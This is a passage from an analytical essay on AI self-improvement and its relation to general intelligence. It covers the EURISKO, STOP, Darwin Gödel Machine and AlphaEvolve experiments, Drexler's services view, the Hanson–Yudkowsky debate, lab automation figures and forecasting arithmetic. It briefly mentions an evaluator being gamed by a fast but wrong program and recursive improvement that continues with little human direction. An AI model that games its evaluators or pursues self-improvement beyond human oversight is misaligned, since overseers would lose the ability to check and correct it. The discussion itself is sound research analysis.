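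The paper also ranks AIs by overall intelligence. A "tool-level" AI does what programmers specify, or learns in one area by a fixed method. A "prehuman" AI has some mind-like behaviour, and an "infrahuman" AI has the same general character as a human mind but is substantially inferior. Yudkowsky suggested testing whether an AI is infrahuman by seeing if people who talk to it recognise a mind. Many chatbot users would say they recognise one, although people are easy to fool.

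He deliberately stopped there, leaving out the stages at which an AI contributes as much as its programmers and then more. Open-ended self-improvement comes after those stages, when progress continues without any programmers. He wrote that "we have no idea" where that point is.

### How high to set the bar

Other writers have been more willing to guess. Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, expected general intelligence to come first and the rewriting of source code about two years later. His company, Webmind, had employed up to 50 scientists and engineers on the design before it collapsed in March 2001. He thought that with new funding the team could finish a first version in 18 to 24 months, and he gave the most likely order of events after that:

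1. Somebody builds a fairly intelligent AI that people can teach and talk to.
2. People teach it about programming languages, algorithms and data structures.
3. It begins to write and improve simple programs.
4. With enough experience of software engineering, mathematics and AI, it begins to improve itself.

Goertzel expected the first version to be considerably stupider than humans overall, so an AI could begin improving itself while well below human level. The last step requires more ability, since the AI must by then be an experienced software engineer. He guessed that it would take a few more years, rather than minutes, to become superhuman.

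He based this order on his work on Webmind, where the hardest part of the design was getting the program to learn procedures. This took so much computing power that he wanted to spread it over thousands or millions of machines. The whole AI is one enormous procedure, so improving it would be the hardest case of this problem. He agreed that it was easy to write a small program that modified itself, but thought such a program was closer to primitive artificial life than to a mind, and that waiting for it to become intelligent would be like waiting for life on Earth to evolve again.

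He thought he disagreed with Yudkowsky, who seemed to him to want self-modification from step 1. The 2002 paper leaves much less of a disagreement, since it also starts with a mind that people have built. The forecast's dates were badly wrong, but its order looks better. Companies built language models that people could talk to, the models became good at programming, and the companies began to announce recursive self-improvement as a goal only after that. However, the models did not need a separate course on algorithms, because they learned programming along with everything else.

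Salamon (2011), who worked at the Singularity Institute, wrote that a feedback loop may begin once an AI is better at AI design than the team of programmers that brought it to that point. This requires only one skill, so an AI that couldn't drive a truck or comfort a patient might still qualify. But the stronger the team is, the better the AI has to be at AI design.

Hall's threshold was a community of machines at the level of research scientists, which he roughly equated with an IQ of 140 for each member. He suggested that a speeded-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself exponentially. He admitted that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. It is also hard to see why there would be a sharp change between two scores within the normal human range, unless research ability changes sharply there.

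The mathematician I. J. Good is usually credited with the most demanding view of how intelligent a machine must be before it can improve itself. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Yampolskiy). Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

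Good described a sufficient condition for an intelligence explosion, not a necessary one. His argument relies only on the machine being better than humans at designing machines, so his conclusion would still follow if it were no better than humans at poetry. People misread him when they cite him as saying that self-improvement can't begin until a machine is better than humans at everything.

Yampolskiy, citing later work by Hall, reports that some people have argued a machine needs "hyperhuman capability" to start recursive self-improvement. He calls this a kind of "Catch 22", because the process was supposed to produce such a machine. He also reports Hall's view that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware and software than to improve itself, because it couldn't compete with a company like Intel. This may explain why the requirement is so high. If the rest of the economy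 is already improving computers and software, a lone AI has to outdo it before its own efforts make much difference.

A company's AI, however, uses hardware that other companies improve, and its work adds to that of the company's researchers. Yampolskiy himself says that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed for self-improvement. He guesses that it is about human level but doesn't rule out a lower minimum.

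### The bootstrap fallacy and EURISKO

All these writers assume that some level of intelligence is enough for self-improvement. But it may be that no machine can improve itself indefinitely, however intelligent it is at the start. Critics call the belief that a machine could do so the "bootstrap fallacy."

Hall traces this criticism to decades of failure. In 1955, John McCarthy and the other organisers of the Dartmouth conference, the meeting that gave AI its name, listed self-improvement among seven topics for study. Researchers then built many systems meant to learn as people do. Those that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area their designers had chosen, and the more general ones learned something new only when somebody programmed it in. Hall accepts that the criticism is right about many particular machines but doubts that it holds for all possible ones.

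Critics most often point to two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and its successor EURISKO. Hall calls this ironic because these programs came closest to the kind of learning people wanted. AM searched for interesting mathematical concepts by building on those it already had. EURISKO also searched for better heuristics to guide its search, and could use heuristics to change one another. Both programs did well at first but then stopped making progress.

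Hall's explanation is that a program of this kind makes its own problem harder. Each discovery can be combined with every earlier one, so the number of combinations to search grows much faster than the number of discoveries. For example, a program that looks for new concepts by combining existing ones in pairs has 45 pairs to examine when it has 10 concepts, 4,950 when it has 100, and 499,500 when it has 1,000. Unless the program gets much better at guessing which pairs are worth examining, each discovery takes longer than the last. EURISKO changed its heuristics to guess better, but they evidently didn't improve fast enough. Genetic programming, which evolves programs through random variation and selection, has the same problem.

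This fits the prerequisite claim well. A mathematician doesn't examine every pair of concepts, because she knows what tends to make a concept useful, and EURISKO had little such knowledge. But the evidence comes from one research programme on the computers of the time. Yudkowsky complained that researchers had treated EURISKO as a failed hypothesis when they could have reused its methods. He guessed that nobody did so because the source code wasn't public and the design was too complicated to copy in an afternoon. So nobody knows how much further the approach would have gone with more computing power.

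There are also theoretical arguments that self-improvement can't get far from any starting point. Yampolskiy describes a result by Matt Mahoney that the nth version of a self-improving program contains at most about log n bits more information than the first. If a program rewrites itself without outside input, anyone who has the first version can obtain the nth by running it and counting to n. The first version and the number n therefore fully describe the nth version, and writing down n takes only about log n bits, or about 20 bits for the millionth version.

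The twenty-bit limit applies to a program's information, not its ability. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, though a short description of the program and the rules of chess would cover most of what went into it. The limit matters more for knowledge of the world, because a program sealed off from new data can't learn the boiling point of a new chemical by rewriting itself. The limit doesn't apply to an AI that can run experiments or read new data.

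Yampolskiy also tries to prove that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of the solution. The program could therefore solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption that it couldn't. The same reasoning would prove that nobody who can't speak French can learn it. "Can't" means "can't at present" in the assumption but "couldn't ever" in the conclusion.

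His better objection is that a system may be too simple to understand itself, as a squirrel is too simple to understand a squirrel's brain. Becoming more intelligent might not help, because a more complex system also has more to understand. This could happen, but a system may be able to improve things it doesn't fully understand, as people do with neural networks.

### A small model of the threshold

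Whether self-improvement continues or stops depends on how much further improvement each improvement brings. Yudkowsky compares this to dominoes, where how many others the first one knocks over matters more than how hard it falls. The model below illustrates the idea with numbers, but nobody has measured its quantities in a real system.

Suppose that programmers improve an AI by one unit, and that every unit of improvement lets the AI find r further units. The original unit brings r more, these bring r², and so on, so the total is

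1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), as long as r is less than 1.

If r is 0.2, the total is 1.25 units, so self-improvement adds only a quarter to what the programmers did. If r is 0.9, the total is 10. If r is 1, each improvement leads to another of the same size, and the total grows without limit. If r is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last.

An optimizing compiler is a good example of a system with a low r. Yampolskiy suggests that a compiler applied to its own code might become 20% more efficient the first time and another 3% the second, and soon stop improving. The second gain is 0.15 times the first, so the total gain under the model is about 20/(1 − 0.15), or 23.5%.

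So far r has been constant, which can't produce a threshold in ability. But if a more able AI is better at finding improvements, r rises with ability. For example, r could equal ability divided by 100, on a scale chosen so that r reaches 1 at 100. An AI at 50 then has an r of 0.5, which rises whenever the AI improves.

Suppose programmers give an AI at 50 an improvement of 3 units. This takes it to 53, where r is 0.53, so the next gain is 0.53 × 3, or about 1.6. The gain after that is about 0.9, and the AI levels off at about 56.6. If an AI at 80 gets the same 3 units, its next gains are about 2.5, 2.1 and 1.9. They keep shrinking, but slowly enough that the AI passes 100 in the twelfth round, after which each gain is larger than the last.

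The size of the programmers' improvement also matters. If they improve the AI at 80 by only 1 unit, it stops at about 86. So even this very simple model has no single level of ability at which self-improvement takes off, because a large enough improvement by the programmers can make a weaker system take off. If the easy improvements run out, r could also fall below 1 again, and the AI would level off at a higher ability than before.

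The scale should measure whatever makes an AI good at finding improvements to AI. That might be programming skill, research judgement or access to more computers, and it doesn't have to be general intelligence. The model shows how a threshold can arise, but not that the threshold depends on general intelligence.

It also shows why a company might find it hard to tell how close its AI was to the threshold, since an AI can do most of the work at a laboratory while remaining below it. If people keep supplying one unit of improvement a month, an AI with an r of 0.5 eventually doubles the rate of progress, and one with an r of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. In both cases, progress would die away if the people stopped working.

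### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Since 2023, researchers have tested self-improvement with programs that call on a language model. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) starts with a short program called the seed improver. Given a piece of code and a way of scoring it, the seed improver asks a language model for better versions and returns the best it finds. The researchers noticed that the improver is itself a piece of code, so it can take itself as the code to improve. They write this as

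Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is a score for improvers. The improver from the previous round appears twice, once as the program making the improvement and once as the program being improved. For instance, a seed that requests one revision of a program might replace itself with a version that requests ten and tests them all.

The score û measures how much an improver improves solutions to other tasks. The researchers hoped that an improver that scored well would also be good at improving itself, since that is another programming task. They also hoped that selecting the best improver in each round would lead to better results over many rounds. The score had to be precise for this to work well. When the researchers replaced the score's source code with an English description, the language model made non-trivial improvements less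 often.

The language model L stays the same in every round, so only part of the improver can change. The same few lines of seed code could make useful changes to themselves or fail to, depending on how capable L was. In terms of the small model, changing L changes r even when the seed is the same. This supports a modest form of the prerequisite claim. L's ability came from ordinary training, not from the seed.

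### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the idea to a larger program. Where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine relied on proof, the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and tests the result. It consists of coding agents, each of which is a collection of code that lets a language model read, write and run programs. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The system chooses one or more parent agents from an archive.
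2. Each parent modifies a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming benchmarks.
4. New agents join the archive, where they can become parents themselves.

The archive is the Darwinian part. It lets the system go back to an older agent and try another direction, instead of working on a single line of agents and possibly getting stuck when that line stops improving.

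The agents became better at the benchmarks. The designers argue that this also shows a capacity for further self-improvement, since an agent modifies itself by programming, and the benchmarks measure programming. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because an agent could become better at fixing bugs that somebody has already described in other people's software and be no better at inventing a new design for an agent. A more direct test would give an early agent and a late agent the same number of attempts at producing a successor and compare the successors, which would come close to measuring r.

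In the experiment, the language model is frozen, the agents can't change the process that manages the archive, and people choose the benchmarks. The agents improve something more like their tools and working habits than their knowledge. These improvements can still matter a lot, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. But with a frozen model, r would probably fall as the agents use up the gains that better tools can bring.

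Choosing benchmarks is also a larger part of the work than it may seem. Yampolskiy points out that a change usually makes a general system better at some things and worse at others, so somebody has to decide whether it counts as an improvement. If one version is better at chess and the other at poker, neither is better overall. Programming benchmarks avoid this problem by measuring one kind of skill.

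### Later self-modifying agents

By 2026, researchers had begun to relax some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score may be worth keeping if its descendants do well, so this method measures the ability to produce improvements more directly. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a software problem rather than in a separate round of self-improvement.

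*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two further systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and have improved at tasks in more than one field. This is a stronger kind of self-improvement by Yudkowsky's definition, because more of the improver can change. That does not mean these systems improve faster or for longer. EURISKO could also change its own heuristics, but its progress still stalled.

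Klainerman accepts that the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve can improve parts of their own machinery, but he doesn't think they come close to a self-sustaining process. That seems right about the experiments so far. AlphaEvolve is the more interesting case for the future because it has worked on the training of its own language model. If a system's changes lead to a better model, and that model finds better changes, the model is no longer fixed as it was in these experiments. For now, people run this larger cycle and decide what goes into the next model.

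### Where the threshold lies

The experiments show that useful self-improvement can begin well below human-level general intelligence. The Self-Taught Optimizer used a language model from 2023 or earlier, and even GPT-4, the best-known model of that year, fell far short of human level by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

These systems don't show that self-improvement can begin without any generality. Each relies on a language model that already knew a great deal about programming and much else from ordinary training by companies. EURISKO, which had no such model, got stuck. This is what one would expect from Yudkowsky's lower bar, but the two kinds of system were built forty years apart and differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. The newer systems also don't rule out improvement by many specialised systems working together.

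No system is known to have crossed the threshold for self-sustaining improvement, but we can still estimate an upper limit for it. If machines could do all the work of the AI research community as well as people do, with the same computers and data, progress could continue without people at roughly its current rate. That would fit Yudkowsky's description of open-ended self-improvement. So the threshold can't be higher than this level of ability, unless research becomes so much harder that human researchers would have stopped making progress too.

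That upper limit doesn't correspond to any particular level of general intelligence. It is higher than the ability of one well-educated adult, who couldn't do the work of a whole field, but it leaves out the many human abilities that AI research never uses. Machines could therefore reach it and still fall short of the broader definitions of AGI. The actual threshold may be much lower, since machines could make up for weaker judgement by running more experiments, though nobody knows how much this would compensate.

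## Self-improvement without a general mind

Nobody at an AI company can do all of its research. Some people design training algorithms while others write tests or lay out chips, and software that can do only one job already handles a good deal of the work. If AI systems took over these jobs one at a time, the research as a whole could become self-improving, even if no single system was generally intelligent.

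### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, worked this idea out most fully. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, by which he means systems that each do a bounded job for a client. One might translate documents and another might design aircraft, and some would have the job of building new services. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities.
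2. To develop a capability is to build a system that has it.
3. The system that does the building doesn't have to change itself.
4. Building AI involves many different tasks, and no single task requires every kind of ability.
5. Specialised systems can therefore do these tasks, including the task of improving the tools that all of them use.
6. So a collection of services can be generally intelligent and keep getting better at producing AI, although no member of it is general or rewrites itself.

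Steps 2 and 3 sound odd because of how people learn. A woman who learns to program changes her own brain, but when she programs a computer she changes something else, so learning and programming seem to be different kinds of activity. Drexler thinks this difference disappears in software. Suppose a company wants a system that translates Welsh. A development service gathers the text, trains a translator, tests it and releases it. The company's services can now translate Welsh, but the development service hasn't changed.

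He also thinks this arrangement would usually work better than a translator that improved itself. A central service can learn from every copy in use, as a maker of self-driving cars can train on millions of miles of driving a day. People can also test each new version before releasing it.

In the fourth step, Drexler describes how AI research already works. It includes developing training algorithms and benchmarks, searching for better network designs, and designing chips. A self-improving agent would have to do all of this too. He argues that putting everything inside one machine doesn't make any of it simpler, and adds the problem of making the parts work as a single independent agent. He therefore expects the research process to start improving itself before any such agent exists. A system on its way to improving itself would become good at AI development before it became good at everything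 else, and its owners could immediately use that skill in their ordinary research.

Drexler supports step 5 mainly with a general argument. If advances in AI will gradually automate every human task, they will also automate AI research. The conclusion follows, but the premise takes for granted that AI can do the hardest parts of research, and the argument doesn't show that *specialised* AI can. His examples, from 2017, were programs that searched for better network designs, better settings and better rules for adjusting a network's weights. People had to define what each program searched through, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

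He also concedes that services and a general agent aren't sharply separated. Services good enough to build anything could build a general agent, and he thinks somebody probably will build one unless others prevent it. He argues only that recursive improvement can happen without such an agent.

The first step makes it harder to use the argument to separate general intelligence from self-improvement. If general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities, then a research process that can develop any capability is generally intelligent by definition. Drexler's subtitle describes AI services "as General Intelligence". So he separates the two in each individual machine, but they nearly coincide in the collection of machines. They still differ, because a process could get steadily better at training language models without being able to develop a robot that repairs roofs.

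In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) builds a formal model on the assumption that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, for much the same reason that factories divide labour. He needs this assumption to show that an AI might refuse to create a more powerful AI that it couldn't control. Because he assumes specialisation, the model is not evidence that self-improvement requires it.

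### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Drexler's picture resembles one that the economist Robin Hanson had defended a decade earlier. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints blog posts from late 2008 in which they debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Both expected AI to improve AI. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve its own code until it was far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected improvements to spread among many systems and companies, so that the whole economy would speed up together.

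Hanson's favourite historical case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart was right about many things, and in 1968 his team showed an audience of a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools never seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's process wasn't recursive enough, since the tools never improved the brains of the people using them.

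Yudkowsky gave two main reasons for expecting one system to do the improving. He compared the brain to an economy with many production lines that all contribute to each human ability. A collection of specialists, each as good as a person at one complicated job, seemed to him as implausible as a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. He allowed that a program could beat people at chess in an inhuman way, but he didn't think one could do biological research at a human level without being able to learn many other jobs.

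His other reason was that AIs would struggle to trade what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts are in effect in different languages. An improvement to one AI's code would be even harder to sell to an AI with a different design. It would be much easier for an AI to make the change to itself, so the gains would stay with the AI that made them.

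Hanson replied that this was only how new technologies begin. Early cars varied widely in design, but manufacturers, suppliers and repair shops later settled on common standards. A programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, and an AI developer who worked alone would need a huge advantage to make up for what others were sharing. He also thought that most of a mind's power lies in its content, meaning the many things it knows and knows how to do. He compared a better-designed mind without that content to a new city in the desert, which wouldn't draw many people away from New York even if it had a better street plan.

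Yudkowsky's best answer was to point to chimpanzees, which have nearly the same brain areas as humans. They know things we don't, such as how to fish ants out of a nest with a stick, but they do no science. He argued that a small difference in architecture let humans acquire content that no other species could, and that four chimpanzees working together can't match one person. Hanson agreed that something important had happened to humans, but thought it mattered because it let them share and accumulate culture. He expected the rest of us to outcompete a group of slightly better-designed humans left by themselves in a forest.

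Developments since 2008 have favored Hanson on sharing. Most leading language models now use variations of the same design, the transformer, and researchers publish many of their methods. Yudkowsky pointed out then that nobody could buy ready-made cognitive content and plug it into a new AI, but today a developer can download a trained model and adapt it in an afternoon. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and language models have got surprisingly far in roughly that way. But he also said an AI would have to inherit much of humanity's accumulated content, which fairly describes training on the internet.

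Yudkowsky's view of specialisation has held up better. Companies use a few large models to write programs, discuss biology and translate Welsh, rather than a separate system for each intellectual job. This is what one would expect if the same underlying processes produce these abilities.

However, neither man's main forecast describes the present very well. Yudkowsky listed the possibility of a mind that does many tasks but can't handle AI theory, and that people push smoothly upwards until it reaches average human ability. He said this would count against him to some degree because it seemed unlikely. It is fairly close to what has happened. He ruled out such a mind passing the level of a very clever human, still without insight into its own workings, and then continuing to improve smoothly.

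### AlphaEvolve

Sienicki and Sienicki write in their October 2026 preprint, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that recursive improvement doesn't necessarily mean one AI rewriting itself. People, AI agents, automatic tests and computers can all be parts of the process.

People often confuse three claims about AI self-improvement. The first is that AI can help with AI research. The second is that better AI can make this help more useful, so that each improvement contributes to the next. The third is that the process can become autonomous enough to continue with little human direction. Evidence for the first claim isn't evidence for the others. For example, The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers, but only within research environments that people had supplied.

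AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms, is the clearest case of a closed loop so far. Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and shows them to a language model, along with their scores.
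3. The model proposes changes. A small, fast model supplies many proposals, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new program, usually on easy tests first, so that it can discard the failures cheaply.
5. Promising programs go into the database, which keeps a variety of approaches as well as the top scorers, and the cycle starts again.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it uses. Training a network means multiplying enormous tables of numbers, which a chip has to cut into smaller tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the table, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule, scoring each candidate by its running time on real chips. Novikov and colleagues collected the table shapes that came up in practice and held back half to check that the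 new rule worked on shapes it hadn't been selected for. The new rule made the multiplication 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The large difference between 23% and 1% is an example of Amdahl's law, which Kaj Sotala, in his summary of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, applies to research groups. If a fraction f of the work becomes n times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

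1/[(1 − f) + f/n].

The two figures imply that this operation took up about 5% of Gemini's training time. AlphaEvolve could therefore have shortened the training by only about 5%, however much it sped up the operation.

A model therefore helped shorten the training of its successors, but only slightly. If each new model found another 1%, ten generations would reduce training time by less than 10%. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each round of this feedback loop takes months. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Both savings are large for a company of Google's size, but they do little to make the next AlphaEvolve more capable.

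The evaluator makes the method work and is also its main limit. AlphaEvolve may try thousands of programs, most of them bad, which is too many for anyone to judge by hand. The score also has to be hard to cheat. If the evaluator measured only speed, the search would soon find a very fast program that returned the wrong answer, so the evaluator has to check the answer too. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that a measure can track what people want quite well until somebody starts optimising it.

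Running time is easy to score, but it is much harder to judge whether a line of research is worth two years of a team's time, because the only reliable test is to do the research. Much of AI research lies in between. An engineer can score a new training method by training a small model with it, but methods that help small models don't always help large ones, and a test at full size may take months.

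### What the laboratories have automated

AlphaEvolve works on problems that people choose for it. The companies' own figures cover much more of their research, but each figure depends on a definition that needs careful reading.

The 80% figure for Claude's share of Anthropic's code is the company's own, from *When AI builds itself* (2026). It covers merged code, meaning code that has become part of the company's shared programs. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The figure leaves out discarded drafts, but it counts a thousand lines of routine tests as a hundred times more than ten lines that contain a new idea. The share can also rise without Claude replacing anybody. If engineers go on writing 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400 that nobody would otherwise have written, Claude's share is 80%.

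In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to measure the research itself more directly. By this measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. The company used its own models to rate the work, and a model might overrate work done by another copy of itself or fail to notice how much a person contributed. Leading 26% of the work also may not mean producing 26% of the progress, because the projects that are easiest to hand over may matter least.

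OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. This definition leaves out deciding exactly what to investigate, which is often the hardest part of a project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still required human intervention. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it can't show much about how often the agents fail. OpenAI also wrote the definition and did the measuring itself.

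An independent study had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

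Two cases are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge a machine's different answer harshly. Kirgis and colleagues also published in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out. Still, their result fits the companies' figures better than it might seem. Anthropic credits Claude with writing most of the code but leading only about a quarter of the research, and OpenAI's intern needs somebody to define its task. This suggests that AI has taken over the engineering faster than the judgement about what to try and whether it worked.

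In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, the figures leave little doubt about the first claim, that AI helps with AI research. They are weaker evidence for the second, because AI doing a rising share of the work doesn't show that the work now produces better successors than it otherwise would, and they don't establish the third.

### Has progress come to depend on the loop?

If AI were making AI research much faster, one might expect models to improve faster too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data to September 2026, gives about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen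 months later, a rate of about 16 points a year.

So the rate has hardly changed since 2024, while Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code went from almost nothing to more than four-fifths. The one clear acceleration came in the spring of 2024, when AI wrote very little of the code, so AI-written code can't have caused it. Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

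This is good evidence against the strongest claims about the loop. If AI had already made research several times as productive, and research were what limited progress, the index should have started rising faster by now. The evidence against a moderate effect is weaker. The difference between 14 and 16 points a year is too small to interpret when it depends on a few models, and a lasting 50% increase in the pace would still be less than a doubling.

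Amdahl's law explains how making programming much faster could speed up AI development only slightly. Suppose that writing code takes up 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it ten times as fast. Development as a whole becomes only 1.37 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the factor would be 1.43, because researchers would still have to wait for chips, experiments and training runs. The 30% is invented, but the overall speedup is limited in the same way wherever programming isn't the main bottleneck.

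Code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 may go into a model released much later, and the research that Claude led in August can hardly have affected any model in Epoch's data.

The harder problem is that nobody knows what would have happened without AI's help. Hanson observed that in most growing systems dozens of factors affect one another, some speeding growth up and others slowing it down, and they usually add up to steady exponential growth. AI research may be like this. If the easy ideas are running out, progress should have slowed, and a steady rate could mean that AI has been making up the difference. But the index would look the same if companies' rapidly growing spending on computers accounted for all of the progress and AI-written code contributed next to nothing.

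The points on the index aren't units of research either. Going from 150 to 167 may have been harder or easier than going from 133 to 150, and a steady rise in points doesn't show which.

Depending on a technology doesn't always lead to acceleration. Cities would be in serious trouble without electricity, but a century of depending on it has mostly not made them grow faster. To find out whether AI research depends on AI in this way, a company could take AI tools away from randomly chosen teams for six months and compare their output with that of the other teams. If the teams without the tools got much less done, the loop would matter, even if Epoch's line was straight. But the experiment would measure how much researchers rely on the tools now, and they might gradually relearn how to work without them.

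### How general the parts are

AlphaEvolve and the companies' research loops, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, work without a human-level general machine, but they rely on language models that are general by the low bar. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse when they limited it to a small language model, and without any language model it would be a form of genetic programming.

Drexler might answer that these are still services, since each does a bounded job. But a service that is "specialised" in his sense can still be general by the low bar. In his own favourite example, he thinks the best possible translation system would know a great deal of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of these and a translator has to understand them. He denies that one agent has to combine every ability and pursue goals of its own, but no version of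 the prerequisite claim, including the one in Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, strictly requires that.

The 2017 programs that Drexler cited are better examples of narrow systems improving AI. A program that searches for network designs can't do anything else, yet some of these programs found designs that beat the ones people had drawn up. But people had to decide what to search for and how to score it, and then put the results into the next system, so the general intelligence in the process came from the researchers.

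This is true of every case so far, and it makes the prerequisite claim hard to test. A useful experiment would be to train a model only on code and AI research, then compare its improvements to AI with those of an ordinary model of the same size. Yudkowsky's comparison with the toaster economy implies that it would do badly, because research draws on abilities that come from outside those fields. If it did just as well, narrower systems could take over more of the loop than today's companies have tried to give them. A real counterexample would have to go further and keep improving with only narrow systems and no people directing them, and nobody has built one.

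## What each relation implies for forecasts

If AGI and self-improving AI are the same thing, there is only one event to forecast, and giving them different dates is a mistake. If a machine can become generally intelligent only by improving itself, self-improving AI has to come first. AGI might follow a month or thirty years later, but the probability that AGI has arrived by a given date can't be higher than the probability that self-improving AI has.

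The prerequisite claim reverses this order if self-improvement requires full, human-level general intelligence. AGI then comes first, and substantial self-improvement can never be more likely than AGI. If self-improvement requires only the lower level of general intelligence that language models reached years ago, the claim no longer constrains the dates. If the routes are separate, either can come first.

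This gives a rough test for any pair of forecasts, but it can only rule views out. Someone who expects self-improvement in 2029 and AGI in 2033 can't hold the prerequisite claim with the high bar. She might hold the necessity claim or just think self-improvement is easier.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster starts with three estimates, all invented for this example:

- There is a 40% chance that people reach AGI by 2035 by the direct route, without a seed.
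- There is a 50% chance that somebody builds a working seed by 2035.
- If somebody does, there is a 60% chance that the seed yields AGI by 2035.

The seed route therefore has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of producing AGI in time. Her conclusion about AGI should depend on which relation she believes in.

| Relation | AGI by 2035 | Effect on her other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 30% | The 40% for the direct route must fall to zero |
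| Separate routes, independent | 58% | All three can stand |
| Prerequisite, with the high bar | 40% | Self-improvement can't exceed 40%, so 50% for a working seed is too high |
| Identity | No consistent answer | The 40% and the 50% contradict each other |

The chance that both routes fail is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. Under the prerequisite claim, the seed route adds nothing to the forecast, because no seed can succeed until people have reached AGI some other way. She could keep her 50% estimate for a working seed if "working" meant only that the program runs and rewrites some of its code, but such a seed wouldn't have a 60% chance of producing AGI.

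She may also be unsure which relation is right. If she gives the necessity claim a 10% chance and independent routes 90%, her estimate for AGI is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 58%, or about 55%. That is only about three points lower than if she were sure the routes were independent, whereas being sure of the necessity claim would lower her estimate to 30%.

### Why the routes are unlikely to be independent

The 58% is the least reliable number in the table because it assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently. Both need chips, electricity, money and capable researchers, and a war or a strict law could stop both. Suppose there is an even chance that the supply of computing power keeps growing. If it does, the direct route has a 70% chance of success and the seed route 50%. If it doesn't, each has 10%. The averages are still 40% and 30%, but the chance that at least one route succeeds is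 now 85% if the supply grows and 19% if it doesn't, which averages 52%.

Dependence can also raise the chance that at least one route succeeds. If companies have only enough chips to pursue one route seriously, the failure of one may free chips for the other. A forecaster who doesn't know how the routes are connected can say only that the chance is between 40%, if the seed works only when the direct route does too, and 70%, if the two never succeed together.

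As of 2026, the two routes have partly merged. AI writes much of the code at companies pursuing what used to be the direct route, and any seed AI they build will probably be a language model they trained in the ordinary way. A forecaster who estimates the two routes separately may count much of the same work twice.

### The AI Futures milestones

The most detailed published forecasts come from a group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a numerical model of how AI takes over AI research, and it dates a series of milestones:

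- **Automated Coder:** an AI that the leading company would sooner keep than its human software engineers, if it had to do its coding without one or the other.
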